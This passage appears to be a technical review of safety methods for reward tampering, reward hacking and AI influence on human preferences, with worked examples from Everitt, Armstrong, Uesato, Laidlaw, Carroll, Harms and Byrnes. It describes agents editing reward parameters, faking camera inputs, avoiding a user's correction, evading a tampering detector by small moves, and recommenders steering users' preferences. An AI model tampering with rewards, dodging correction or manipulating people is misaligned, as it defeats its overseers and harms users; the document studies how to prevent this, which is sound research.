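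Everitt and colleagues leave part of the baseline to the designer. In their definition, an agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by violating a condition the designer relied on, such as the condition that the agent will not edit the code. It tampers with the inputs if it changes the relation between the world and the observations beyond the range the designer intended. For example, the agent can turn a camera without tampering, but not tape a picture of a diamond to the lens. Identifying tampering therefore requires knowing what the designer intended, which a description of the environment leaves out.

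### Freezing the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues illustrate their proposals with a gridworld of rocks and diamonds. The reward at each step is

R_t = θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are +1 for θ_diamond and −1 for θ_rock. The program mistakenly rewards rocks at first, and the user corrects it if the agent passes by. The agent can also flip either value by standing on a particular tile. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent gets the most reward by setting both values to +1 and bringing both rocks and diamonds to the goal area. With one of each there, it gets 2 points a step, while the intended reward function would give 0.

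Current-reward-function optimization, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, removes the incentive to tamper with the reward function. At time k, the agent maximizes Σ R(S_t; θ_k) instead of Σ R(S_t; θ_t), so it scores every future state with its current reward function. Changing the function's later parameters therefore does not raise the score. The method uses a starting-state baseline that updates at each time step.

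The agent's behavior toward the user depends on how it plans. If it foresees that a correction would make it collect diamonds later, the correction scores badly under its current reward function, so the agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though its current reward function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or seek them out. In the example, its route happens to pass the user, who corrects the function, and the agent then gathers diamonds. If the user were not on its route, it would keep gathering rocks.

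The result for this second kind of planning assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the function, the agent may have a reason to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

To deal with input tampering, Everitt and colleagues take up Bill Hibbard's suggestion of calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs instead of its camera image. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens can still know that no diamond is there. In this case, the designer freezes the agent's current model for turning observations into beliefs. The reward function must also interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent can gain by entering a belief state that the function misinterprets.

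### Learning a reward without steering it

A frozen reward function is of little use if the agent is supposed to keep learning what people want. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions that limit how far an agent can steer what it learns. The paper describes a learning process ρ by P(R | h, ρ), the probability that ρ gives to reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations.

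The process is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns probabilities to reward functions from the environment μ alone, and for every R and h

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

where ξ is the agent's initial belief about which environment it is in. The agent's actions can then reveal the right reward function but not change it.

A process is unriggable, which is a weaker condition, if the agent cannot change the reward function it expects to learn. Let e_ρ(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after h. From any partial history h_m, the sum

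Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) · e_ρ(h)

must be the same for every policy π.

In one example, a child decides between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor by asking one parent, whose answer settles the matter. The banker reward function is easier to satisfy and yields 10, while the doctor function yields 1. The same learning process can meet both conditions, only one, or neither, depending on the child's beliefs about the parents.

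| Belief about the parents | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Their answers are independent, and either is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

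If the parents agree, the answer is a fact about the family that either parent can reveal. If their answers are independent, the choice of parent can change the answer, though not the odds. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father doctor. Asking the mother makes the banker function certain, so η would have to give it a probability of 1 in this family. Asking the father makes the doctor function certain, so η would also have to give the banker function a probability of 0, which is impossible.

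A riggable process can even lead an agent to do worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either function. The child gets 10 − 1 = 9 points by asking her and only 1 by asking the father, so the child asks her. But asking the father would score higher under both functions, with 10 points instead of 9 under the banker function and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor function.

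An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the point if its side loses. Either way, the chance that it ends up with a reward for white winning is 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule.

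### What another policy would have taught the agent

Armstrong and colleagues show that a counterfactual baseline can make any learning process uninfluenceable. If people tell an agent to maximize the reward that will be in an envelope in an hour, it can write the reward itself. If they tell it to maximize what would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on, writing its own message achieves nothing. In general, the designer chooses a default policy π and uses what the original process would have learned under that policy:

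P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

They tested this in a small gridworld version of the career example. Money is worth 10 under the banker function, a stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function, and each step costs 0.1. The default policy goes straight to the mother, so the counterfactual agent takes her answer as correct. An ordinary agent adopts the first answer it hears and gives both functions equal weight if it asks nobody. The table shows the rewards for each answer the mother might give.

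| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent's behaviour | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say doctor, the ordinary agent avoids asking because it expects 4.9 points if it stays uncertain. But the scores assume that the mother is right only because the default policy leads to asking her. If the default policy had led to asking the father, the ordinary agent would have scored 5.2 in the third row.

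Everitt and colleagues apply the same method to the rocks and diamonds example, using a default policy of going to the user and staying there. The agent predicts that the user would have corrected the reward function under that policy, so it gathers diamonds. It still has a reason to learn more about what the function would have been, and they warn that this could include forcefully interrogating the user. Path-specific objectives extend the method to other things an agent should not use as a means.

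Another approach, direct learning, treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and people's feedback as evidence about it. This requires no default policy, but the designer must specify how likely each piece of feedback would be under each possible intention. A model that assumes feedback is rational may not fit feedback that the agent has tampered with.

### Making the agent indifferent

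*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses counterfactuals to remove an agent's interest in an event that affects its reward. In the paper's example, a robot hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks at the bar. Half the customers are adults, and appearance correctly indicates age two-thirds of the time. When handing out wristbands, the robot loses a point if it asks for identification or if a human check of a random 1% of customers finds that it made a mistake. At the bar, it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. Judging by appearance at the door earns it about 0.50 points per customer, but giving everyone a wristband earns 0.99.

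Armstrong and O'Rourke's policy counterfactual replaces "has a wristband" with "would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification". The robot then gains nothing from extra wristbands. But people can no longer use the wristbands to control the robot, because removing a customer's wristband does not change whether the customer would have had one under the default policy. To restore this control, they propose tying the reward to events that the robot cannot influence, such as the random human check.

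Another of their methods compensates an agent when people change its reward function. At that point, the agent receives the most reward it could have expected under the old function minus what it expects under the new one. If these are 10 and 4, it receives 6, which brings its total to the 10 it would have expected without the change. The agent then has no reason to resist the change or to help with it.

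### Feedback on a different action

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that doesn't require estimating the untampered feedback. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It performs one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

Suppose the agent can work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to any rating the agent receives. If the agent asks the supervisor to rate the action it performs, it receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press the button. Now suppose the agent performs each action half the time and independently chooses which action to ask about. The button then inflates half the ratings of each action, so the average is 6 for working and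 5 for pressing the button. Both averages are inflated by 5, so the true difference of 1 point remains.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, because some actions may raise their own ratings. Persuading a supervisor that persuasion is acceptable would have this effect. If pressing the button adds 10 only to ratings of the button, the averages become 1 for working and 5 for the button. The method could still work if such actions are rare enough. In this example, working keeps the higher average as long as the agent presses the button less than a tenth of the time.

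They tested the method in REALab on a task with small apples worth 1 point each and a large apple worth 10 behind a locked door. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. The approval agents below choose each action for its immediate rating and learn by Q-learning or policy gradients, both standard algorithms.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
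|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards it cannot influence | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate serves as a baseline for accidental tampering. Much of the improvement came from approval alone, because an agent that considers only the next rating has no reason to go to the blocks so it can tamper later. Penalizing detected tampering failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

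The ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, and each result is an average over only two training runs. The experiment therefore supports the method where approval is accurate. Accurate approval is harder to get from people, who would have to rate actions without ever seeing their results.

### A correction that the agent prompted

Suppose an assistant reports a mistake in its reward function, and the user, who would not have noticed it otherwise, corrects the function. The assistant has influenced its reward process, but this should not count as tampering.

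| Method | Is there a reason to report the mistake? | Does the agent follow the correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Current function, foreseeing later changes | No, there is a reason to hide it | Yes |
| Current function, ignoring later changes | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual, default policy stays silent | No | No |
| Counterfactual, default policy reports mistakes | Yes, to learn the user's answer | Yes |
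| Compensation for the change | No | Yes |
| Decoupled approval | Yes, if the supervisor approves of such reports | Yes, once the ratings reflect it |

The counterfactual method with a silent default policy gives the worst result. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent using this method may ignore a real update that would not have happened under the default policy. Here the agent would keep pursuing the mistaken goal after the user had fixed it. A default policy that reports mistakes avoids this, but the designer has to foresee which kinds of help to include.

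Requiring the learning process to be unriggable causes a similar difficulty. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer would have to settle a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns from a counterfactual but ignores possible changes to the learning process when it plans. If the counterfactual causes trouble, people can replace it, and the agent has no reason to stop them.

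### Falling below a reference policy

Reward hacking is a broader problem than tampering, in which optimizing an imperfect reward produces bad results as measured by the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of it in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a trusted policy as the baseline for defining reward hacking, and call it the base policy.

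Their definition starts with a proxy reward R̃ that correlates with the true reward R over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

E[ ((R̃ − J(π_base, R̃)) / σ_R̃) · ((R − J(π_base, R)) / σ_R) ] = r, with r > 0

J(π, R) is the average discounted reward of policy π under R, and the σs are standard deviations under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if a policy π optimized for the proxy ends up with

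J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

The correlation condition excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies. An agent that maximizes the negative of the true reward does badly, but it hasn't hacked anything. In a traffic simulation, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short commutes under ordinary human driving. But the automated cars optimizing it blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved quickly while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

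Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five environments. The table shows the true reward, with the traffic and glucose figures in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
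| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The tomato world is a case of input tampering, in which the robot gains proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler from where every plant appears watered. The last column gives the best-tuned results of a penalty on χ², a measure of how far the agent's behaviour departs from that of the base policy. The penalty comes from a theorem:

(J(π, R) − J(π_base, R)) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [ (J(π, R̃) − J(π_base, R̃)) / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

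If r is 0.8, χ² is 4 and the agent raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 16 instead, the lower bound is −0.5 standard deviations, so the true reward may have fallen.

A poor base policy makes the definition too lenient. In the traffic simulation, a true reward of −50 counts as hacking if the base policy is human driving, but not if it is a policy that already blocks the ramps and scores −57.38. An agent that tampers can also escape the definition by doing enough useful work to keep its true reward above the base policy's, though tests of reward-seeking check for such behaviour directly. The theorem guarantees near-optimal results only if the base policy is itself near-optimal, and it does not cover an improvement that requires an action the base policy never takes. A very good base policy makes the definition too strict,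 as Marklund and colleagues objected.

Skalse and colleagues use no reference policy. They call two reward functions hackable if there are any policies π and π′ for which

J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′)

Suppose a user values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic earns the robot 1 point and cleaning the other two rooms earns it 0, while the user values these outcomes at 1 and 2 points. The two reward functions order the outcomes oppositely, so the pair is hackable. If the robot's reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, no two choices of rooms are ordered oppositely.

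This definition applies to reward functions, not to conduct, and it is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies includes all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies alike or one of them is constant, so almost any imperfect proxy fails. Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold can be applied to what a robot actually did, but the result depends on the reference policy. A robot that cleans only the attic does worse than a policy that cleans two rooms, but not worse than one that cleans none.

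### Reference policies for language models

For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues use as the baseline the model after supervised training on example responses and before reinforcement learning. Developers already penalize departures from that model during training on human feedback. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the same definition and names the reference policy explicitly. In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. They did not train a model on it directly, because a model optimized enough against it could hack it too.

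The usual penalty compares the probabilities of individual responses, which is adequate for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time but can miss large differences in behavior when an agent acts over many steps. In the glucose simulation, a policy that tended to give slightly less insulin than the base policy stayed close to it in each decision, yet the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare the situations the two policies reach as well as the actions they choose.

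The reference model must also not tamper. If earlier training has taught it to, a later model can tamper just as much without falling below the baseline, and the definition will miss it.

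## Choosing a baseline for changes in beliefs and preferences

An AI system that talks to people or picks what they read will change some of what they believe and want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and notes that researchers disagree about how to separate it from legitimate influence. A baseline can show how far the system moved a person, and one kind of baseline also shows whether the move was in a good direction, but a baseline can't show whether the influence was covert or intentional.

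### Why the starting state fails

People change for many reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence of this from psychology and economics. Adolescents care a lot about novelty and the approval of their peers, while older people care more about close relationships. Someone who plans to wait for a larger reward often takes a smaller one when the smaller one becomes available. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, so even a system that only offers choices will change preferences.

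Asking people what they want can change the answer too. More people favour a medical treatment when a doctor gives its survival rate than when the doctor gives the equivalent death rate. The news assistant's user scored 40 out of 100 on the first day. A differently worded question might have produced 44, which would reduce the measured influence from 15 points to 11.

The larger problem is that using a person's initial state as the baseline can lead an agent to interfere with them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, call a person's initial preferences a "very crude" baseline, because a system that optimized for them alone would try to keep the person from changing. In the sushi restaurant example, an agent that uses the initial state as its baseline takes away a customer's dinner. An agent that tried to preserve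 a person's initial opinions would likewise have a reason to stop them from learning.

### Natural preference shifts

Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare a user with someone who could see all the available content and choose freely from it. They call the changes in that person's preferences natural preference shifts. Because nobody has data on such people, Carroll and colleagues instead use a recommender that picks items at random. This removes the recommender's influence over which items appear, and they treat it as an approximation to having no recommender.

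A random selection is only an approximation, because it still reflects whatever is in the catalogue. If most of the available articles oppose a policy, most of the articles in a random feed will too. This could explain why the user in the opening example ends at 46 with random articles and 48 with no assistant.

In their model, a user's preferences at time t are a list of numbers u_t, and an item is a list x_t of the same length. The item's value to the user is u_t · x_t, the sum of the products of matching entries. The distance between the user's actual preferences and the baseline is

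D = Σ_t E[ u_t · x_t − u_t^safe · x_t ]

where x_t is the item the user actually chose and u_t^safe is what their preferences would have been in the baseline case. Suppose the two entries stand for politics and sport. After a month the user's preferences are (0.9, 0.1), but with random articles they would have been (0.2, 0.1). A purely political article is worth 0.9 to the actual user and 0.2 to the baseline user, so choosing it adds 0.7 to the distance.

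This measure suits a recommender that changes people to fit its content, but it misses other changes. If the feed had made the user lose interest in sport and then showed only politics, the distance would be zero.

#### Estimating the shift

Preferences are not visible in a platform's records, which contain only what it showed people and what they clicked. Carroll and colleagues therefore assume a rule that connects the two:

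P(user picks x) ∝ P(x in the selection) · exp(β · u_t · x)

Here β sets how consistently the user picks the items they value more. If two items are equally common and one is worth 1 more to the user than the other, the user is about 2.7 times as likely to pick it when β is 1, and about 55 times as likely when β is 4.

A neural network takes a user's history and predicts their next preferences. The rule turns this prediction into click probabilities, and training adjusts the network so that these match the real clicks. To estimate how a new recommender would affect preferences, the method draws a selection from that recommender, simulates the user's click, adds the click to the history and repeats. Averaging many runs gives the expected preferences at each later time. Running the same procedure with random selections gives the baseline.

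The network has to predict the effects of a recommender that is not in its data. Carroll and colleagues expect this to work if the data come from many different recommenders.

#### The penalty and the experiment

The training objective combines the random-recommender baseline with the starting state. If the designer subtracts a third of each distance from engagement, the remainder is proportional to

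u_t · x_t + u_0 · x_t + u_t^rnd · x_t

where u_0 stands for the starting preferences and u_t^rnd for those under the random recommender. The system then scores best with items that the actual user, the original user and the randomly fed user would all value. Carroll and colleagues describe the combination as hedging their bets about what preference changes are worth.

They tested the method on simulated users because they could check estimated preferences against true ones only in simulation. Preferences were directions on a circle, and all users began near 130°. Users' choices were more predictable when their preferences were near 80° or 270°, where β, the measure of predictability, reached 1 and 4 respectively. A recommender could therefore raise engagement by moving users towards those points. Users also tended to adopt preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy.

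The table shows the value of the chosen items over an episode, averaged over 1,000 runs. A short-sighted recommender maximizes its objective one step at a time, while a long-term one plans ahead.

| Recommender | By actual preferences | By starting preferences | By random-recommender preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
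| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement and moved users' preferences into one region far from where they began. Judged by their original preferences, users' eventual choices had slightly negative value. The penalty reduced the distance from the random-recommender baseline from 8.58 to 0.71, and engagement fell by about 30%. The paper describes this drop in engagement as slight, but a company would probably notice it.

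The last row also shows that D can be negative, so it is not a true distance. Measured from the starting preferences, D is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, because the items suited the original users better than the actual ones.

These results used the true model of the users. When the researchers trained and evaluated recommenders with the learned model instead, the penalized long-term recommender still ranked above the unpenalized one. But the learned model overestimated the value of the unpenalized recommender, which shifted people most. Judged by the preferences users would have had under a random recommender, the estimated value of its items was 1.48, while the true value was −1.83. The estimates could therefore help choose between two recommenders, but a test that required a value above zero would have wrongly passed the unpenalized one.

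Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that manipulation would be advantageous, and that real people's preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, which may take much more data to model. They also warn that the method will penalize some safe policies, because no list of trusted shifts is complete. For example, a feed that teaches someone to enjoy chamber music moves their preferences away from where random items would have left them, and the penalty applies to this shift as it would to any other. A large distance is therefore a better reason to investigate a policy than to conclude that it is manipulative.

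### Comparing with an AI that does nothing

For an AI that works for one person, the obvious alternative is the inaction baseline, or null policy. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Max Harms used it in a proposed measure of corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

Here π is the AI's policy and π₀ is doing nothing. Empowerment is how much the AI increases the user's ability to shape outcomes through their own actions. P(V | π) gives the probability of each set of values the user might end up with. The term sim is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. One option Harms gives is sim = e^(−D), where D is now the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

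Suppose a user has a 20% chance of coming to care strongly about farm animals if the AI does nothing, and a 50% chance under its policy. Then

D = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.22

so sim is 0.8 and the AI loses a fifth of its score. The loss is the same whether it lied to the user or the user asked for an introduction to ethics.

Harms acknowledged this when proposing the measure. The measure discourages an AI from helping people change in ways they would endorse on reflection, even by talking about the history of philosophy. An AI that had already changed someone's values might brainwash them to reverse the change, which is offsetting applied to a person. Harms adopted this part of the formula as a stopgap for toy problems, and withdrew the whole formula in 2025 because of a separate flaw in the empowerment half.

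#### Manipulation by other people

A commenter on the proposal objected that the AI could not defend its user against manipulation by others, apparently even at the user's request. If a propagandist would have changed the user's values, the baseline includes that change, so preventing it counts as a deviation. Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse, since the AI could not even give the user general tools for self-protection and, in the extreme case, might manipulate the user on behalf of whoever would otherwise have done so.

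The opening example was a mild case of this. Fabricated stories would have moved the user to 48, and an assistant that debunked them left the user at 39. If the assistant is scored on matching the baseline, it scores higher by letting the stories through, or by spreading them itself if something else blocks them.

#### The world in which the AI does nothing

The same commenter asked what the world would be like if the AI really did nothing. Harms's own text gives one answer. The owners would presumably switch off an idle AI and build another, which might change the user's values over the years. The real AI would then have a reason to make the changes that its imagined replacement would have made.

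Widely used products raise a similar difficulty. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomized study from before the 2018 US election, in which people who lost access to Facebook followed the news less and became less politically polarized. Removing a system that people rely on changes what they read and do, so it doesn't show what they would be like free from influence.

Harms suggested shortening the counterfactual. Suppose a quantum coin gives the AI a minuscule chance of freezing for one minute. The user's values are then compared with what they would be if the AI froze. Nobody would replace the AI for being idle for one minute, and the user's values would hardly change in that time, so the AI could build defences for the user when asked.

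This is a stepwise inaction baseline, so it penalizes gradual changes too little. If the AI raises the chance of caring strongly about animals from 20% to 50% in one step, it loses 20% of its score. If it goes through 30% and 40% on the way, it loses less than 3% at each step. Each new comparison uses a baseline that already includes the earlier changes, so the penalty never reflects the total change.

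#### Facts, plans and terminal values

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argued that Harms understated how bad the stopgap is, since even plain true information can change what a person wants. Harms replied that the measure concerns only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. So an AI may tell the user that a shop is closed, because this changes only their plan to go there. But it shouldn't change how much the user cares about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs suffering. Harms allowed an exception for a story that counteracts some other pressure and so keeps the user closer to the baseline.

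Byrnes conceded that the original objection might be an overstatement, but a practical difficulty remains. Byrnes works on AI with a motivation system modelled on the human brain's, and has no good idea how to give such an AI a goal that depends on something as abstract as the line between plans and terminal values. This difficulty concerns training, so the definition could still be useful for judging an AI from outside.

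The reply avoids classifying ordinary help as manipulation, but it also misses some deception. If the AI falsely tells the user that the shop is closed, the user's terminal values stay the same, so the measure detects no change. Changes in opinion are even harder to classify. If the user's support for a policy rises from 48 to 55, they may have learned that it was cheaper than they thought, or they may have come to care more about the people it helps. Only the second would count, and we can't tell which happened by asking only about support.

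Another commenter proposed a baseline that depends on the request. When a user asks an AI to teach them philosophy, the AI would compare the ways it could do so and avoid those with unusually large or small effects on the user's values. An ordinary course would then be acceptable even though it changes the student. Harms liked the idea but worried that if a propagandist paid AIs to instil certain values, an AI could use the permitted influence on the propagandist's behalf. The commenter agreed that both the kind and the amount of influence would have to be ordinary.

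### The reflective baseline

None of these baselines separates a good change from a bad one of the same size. Byrnes considers one that does, namely what the person would eventually conclude alone, with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. Under this baseline, whether an AI is counselling or manipulating someone depends on whether it moves them towards that conclusion or away from it.

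To score this, let e be the reflective endpoint, b where the person would be without the AI, and x where they actually are. Then

score = |b − e| − |x − e|

A positive score means the AI brought the person closer to their own considered view. The formula still uses b, so the reflective baseline supplements the inaction baseline instead of replacing it.

In the opening example, b is 48 and x is 55. If the user would settle on 60 after long reflection, the assistant has reduced the distance to that endpoint from 12 points to 5, so its 7 points of influence count in its favour. This result depends on where the user would settle.

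| Reflective endpoint | Distance without the assistant | Distance with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | 5 | +7 |
| 52 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 50 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| 40 | 8 | 15 | −7 |

The sign changes at 51.5, halfway between 48 and 55, so a judge doesn't need to know the endpoint exactly. An estimate of 60, accurate to within 8 points, is enough to conclude that the assistant helped.

This baseline also gives the right result for the fabricated stories. Debunking them leaves the user at 39 instead of 48, so if the user's considered view is 40, debunking scores 8 − 1 = +7. But if the considered view were 60, an assistant that invented stories to push the user from 48 to 60 would get the highest possible score, 12. The measure rewards reaching the considered view by any route, so a definition based on it would need a separate rule against deception.

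#### Whether there is one endpoint

The reflective endpoint may not be unique. A comment on Byrnes's post gives the example of how much a person cares for cats compared with dogs, where each experience has half the effect of the one before. For the news assistant, suppose the first argument the user considers moves them 10 points, the second 5, the third 2.5 and so on, and each can push either way. A user who starts at 40 could then end up anywhere between 20 and 60, depending on which arguments come first. They would reach 60 if every argument pushed them upwards.

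The comment describes a proposal, from an appendix to an Alignment Research Center report, to deal with this by consulting many possible future selves. The AI would act only if the selves resulting from all its possible actions, taken together, would approve. If upward and downward arguments are equally likely, these selves average 40, and the assistant that scored +7 now scores −7.

The average depends on which futures are included and how much weight each gets. Suppose instead that only one experience would move the user, up by 20 points, and that half the futures include it. The average is then 50 and the score is −3. Someone has to decide how likely that experience is, and this decision determines the result as much as any fact about the user does.

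Byrnes adds that a person might go mad with unlimited time, and that it is unclear what fraction of people would reach true beliefs even under ideal conditions. A commenter on the post describes humans as bundles of contradictory desires with no coherent endpoint. Acting on an estimate is also risky, because an AI that was confident its user would settle on 60 might discount the user's objections today. Byrnes therefore asks whether such an AI would still accept correction.

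#### Whether anyone could know it

Nobody can observe the result of unlimited reflection, so no experiment can fully check a prediction of it. Another commenter suggests a more modest prediction, in which a designer chooses a slow process of forming opinions that people trust and trains a fast AI to predict its results. The AI would learn from people's actual opinions and how they changed over time, so nobody would have to supply the right answers.

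The same commenter uses an idea from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen to decide which changes belong in such a process. Ideally, a person who found out today what they will believe tomorrow would adopt that belief now. This does not apply to changes that people expect to come from drink, forgetting or being lied to. Many people refuse heroin although they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they do not regard that change in their preferences as legitimate.

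This replaces a single distant endpoint with a judgment about each step, which people could at least make. The commenter admits that "legitimate" and "illegitimate" are only labels and that what makes a change legitimate is still a big question. It also matters whose preferences we use to judge a change, since a brainwashed person will usually approve of the brainwashing.

### Limiting the total influence

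If nobody can say which changes are good, a designer can still limit how much change the AI causes. The budget B and limit δ of Kanwal and Tran do this, under the name of bounded influence. If θ_t is the person's preference state at time t and π₀ is the reference policy, the divergence is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

where d is a measure of distance and E the expected value. A policy π is admissible only if

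Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

Suppose the budget B is 30 and the step limit δ is 8, with one measurement a week. The table applies these limits to four kinds of influence.

| Influence | Weekly divergence | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A push that grows by a point a week for eight weeks | 1, 2, … 8 | 36 | Over budget |
| A sudden push in the three weeks before a vote | 8, 8, 8, then 0 | 24 | Admissible |
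| A useful lesson with a lasting effect, over eleven weeks | 3 each week | 33 | Over budget |
| An even chance of a push 20 points up or 20 points down | 0 each week | 0 | Admissible |

The budget catches the slow push in the eighth week, when the total divergence passes 30. A stepwise baseline would miss it because the divergence at each step never exceeds the step limit.

It misses the push before the vote because the effect is large but brief. The step limit also misses this push because it allows a jump from 0 to 8. A true speed limit, such as a maximum increase of 2 points a week, would rule out the jump but allow the slow push, so the two limits would cover different tactics.

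The lesson exceeds the budget because its effect counts again every week. After ten weeks the AI has used up the budget, even if it taught the user only once. To stay within the budget it would have to make the user forget the lesson, so the constraint can encourage offsetting, just as Harms's measure can. The total also depends on how often someone measures. Daily measurements would make each of the first three totals roughly seven times as large, and a budget of 30 would then rule out almost everything.

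The last row passes because the formula compares averages. If the user would be at 48 under the reference policy, and the AI leaves them at either 28 or 68 with equal probability, the expected value is still 48. The formula could therefore show no influence from a system that polarized its users. Averaging each user's distance from 48 would reveal the 20-point shifts, but it would also include ordinary variation, since not everyone ends at exactly 48 under the reference policy.

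Bounded influence covers preferences but leaves out false beliefs that don't affect them. Kanwal and Tran add a separate constraint, epistemic integrity, for the factual beliefs on which preferences depend. It requires that the expected error in each such belief never increases from one step to the next. The baseline is the starting state, updated at every step, so an AI can violate the constraint because of errors it didn't cause. For example, if a user's belief about the price of a policy goes out of date while the assistant is silent, the error grows and the assistant violates the constraint.

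An assistant can also satisfy this constraint while steering a user with carefully selected true facts, because each fact makes the user's beliefs more accurate. Only the limits on preference change could catch this, and they would apply equally to a balanced lesson with the same effect.

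## Testing what the system steers towards instead of what it changes

Comparing against a baseline measures how far an AI system moves the world or a person. The main alternative is to test whether the system gains from the change or aims at it. A news assistant that moves a user 15 points by reporting accurately would pass this test if it would score just as well without moving the user. An assistant that moves the user only 2 points would fail if it does so because angrier users click more.

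### Incentives to control a variable

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive, which an agent has on a variable X if its influence on X affects its own reward. Let U be the agent's total reward and X_d the value that X would have taken under some alternative decision d. U_{X_d} is then the reward if the agent acts as it really does but X takes the value X_d. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy π*,

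E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa]

where pa is what the agent observes before deciding.

Suppose the recommender from their example, described earlier, would get the following numbers of clicks.

| Posts shown | Clicks, with the opinion that apolitical posts produce | Clicks, with the opinion that political posts produce |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | 6 | 4 |
| Political | 5 | 8 |

An ordinary recommender would get 6 clicks by showing apolitical posts and 8 by showing political posts, so it shows political posts. If the user saw those posts but held the opinion that apolitical posts would have given them, the recommender would get 5 clicks. It has an incentive to control the user's opinion because 5 differs from 8.

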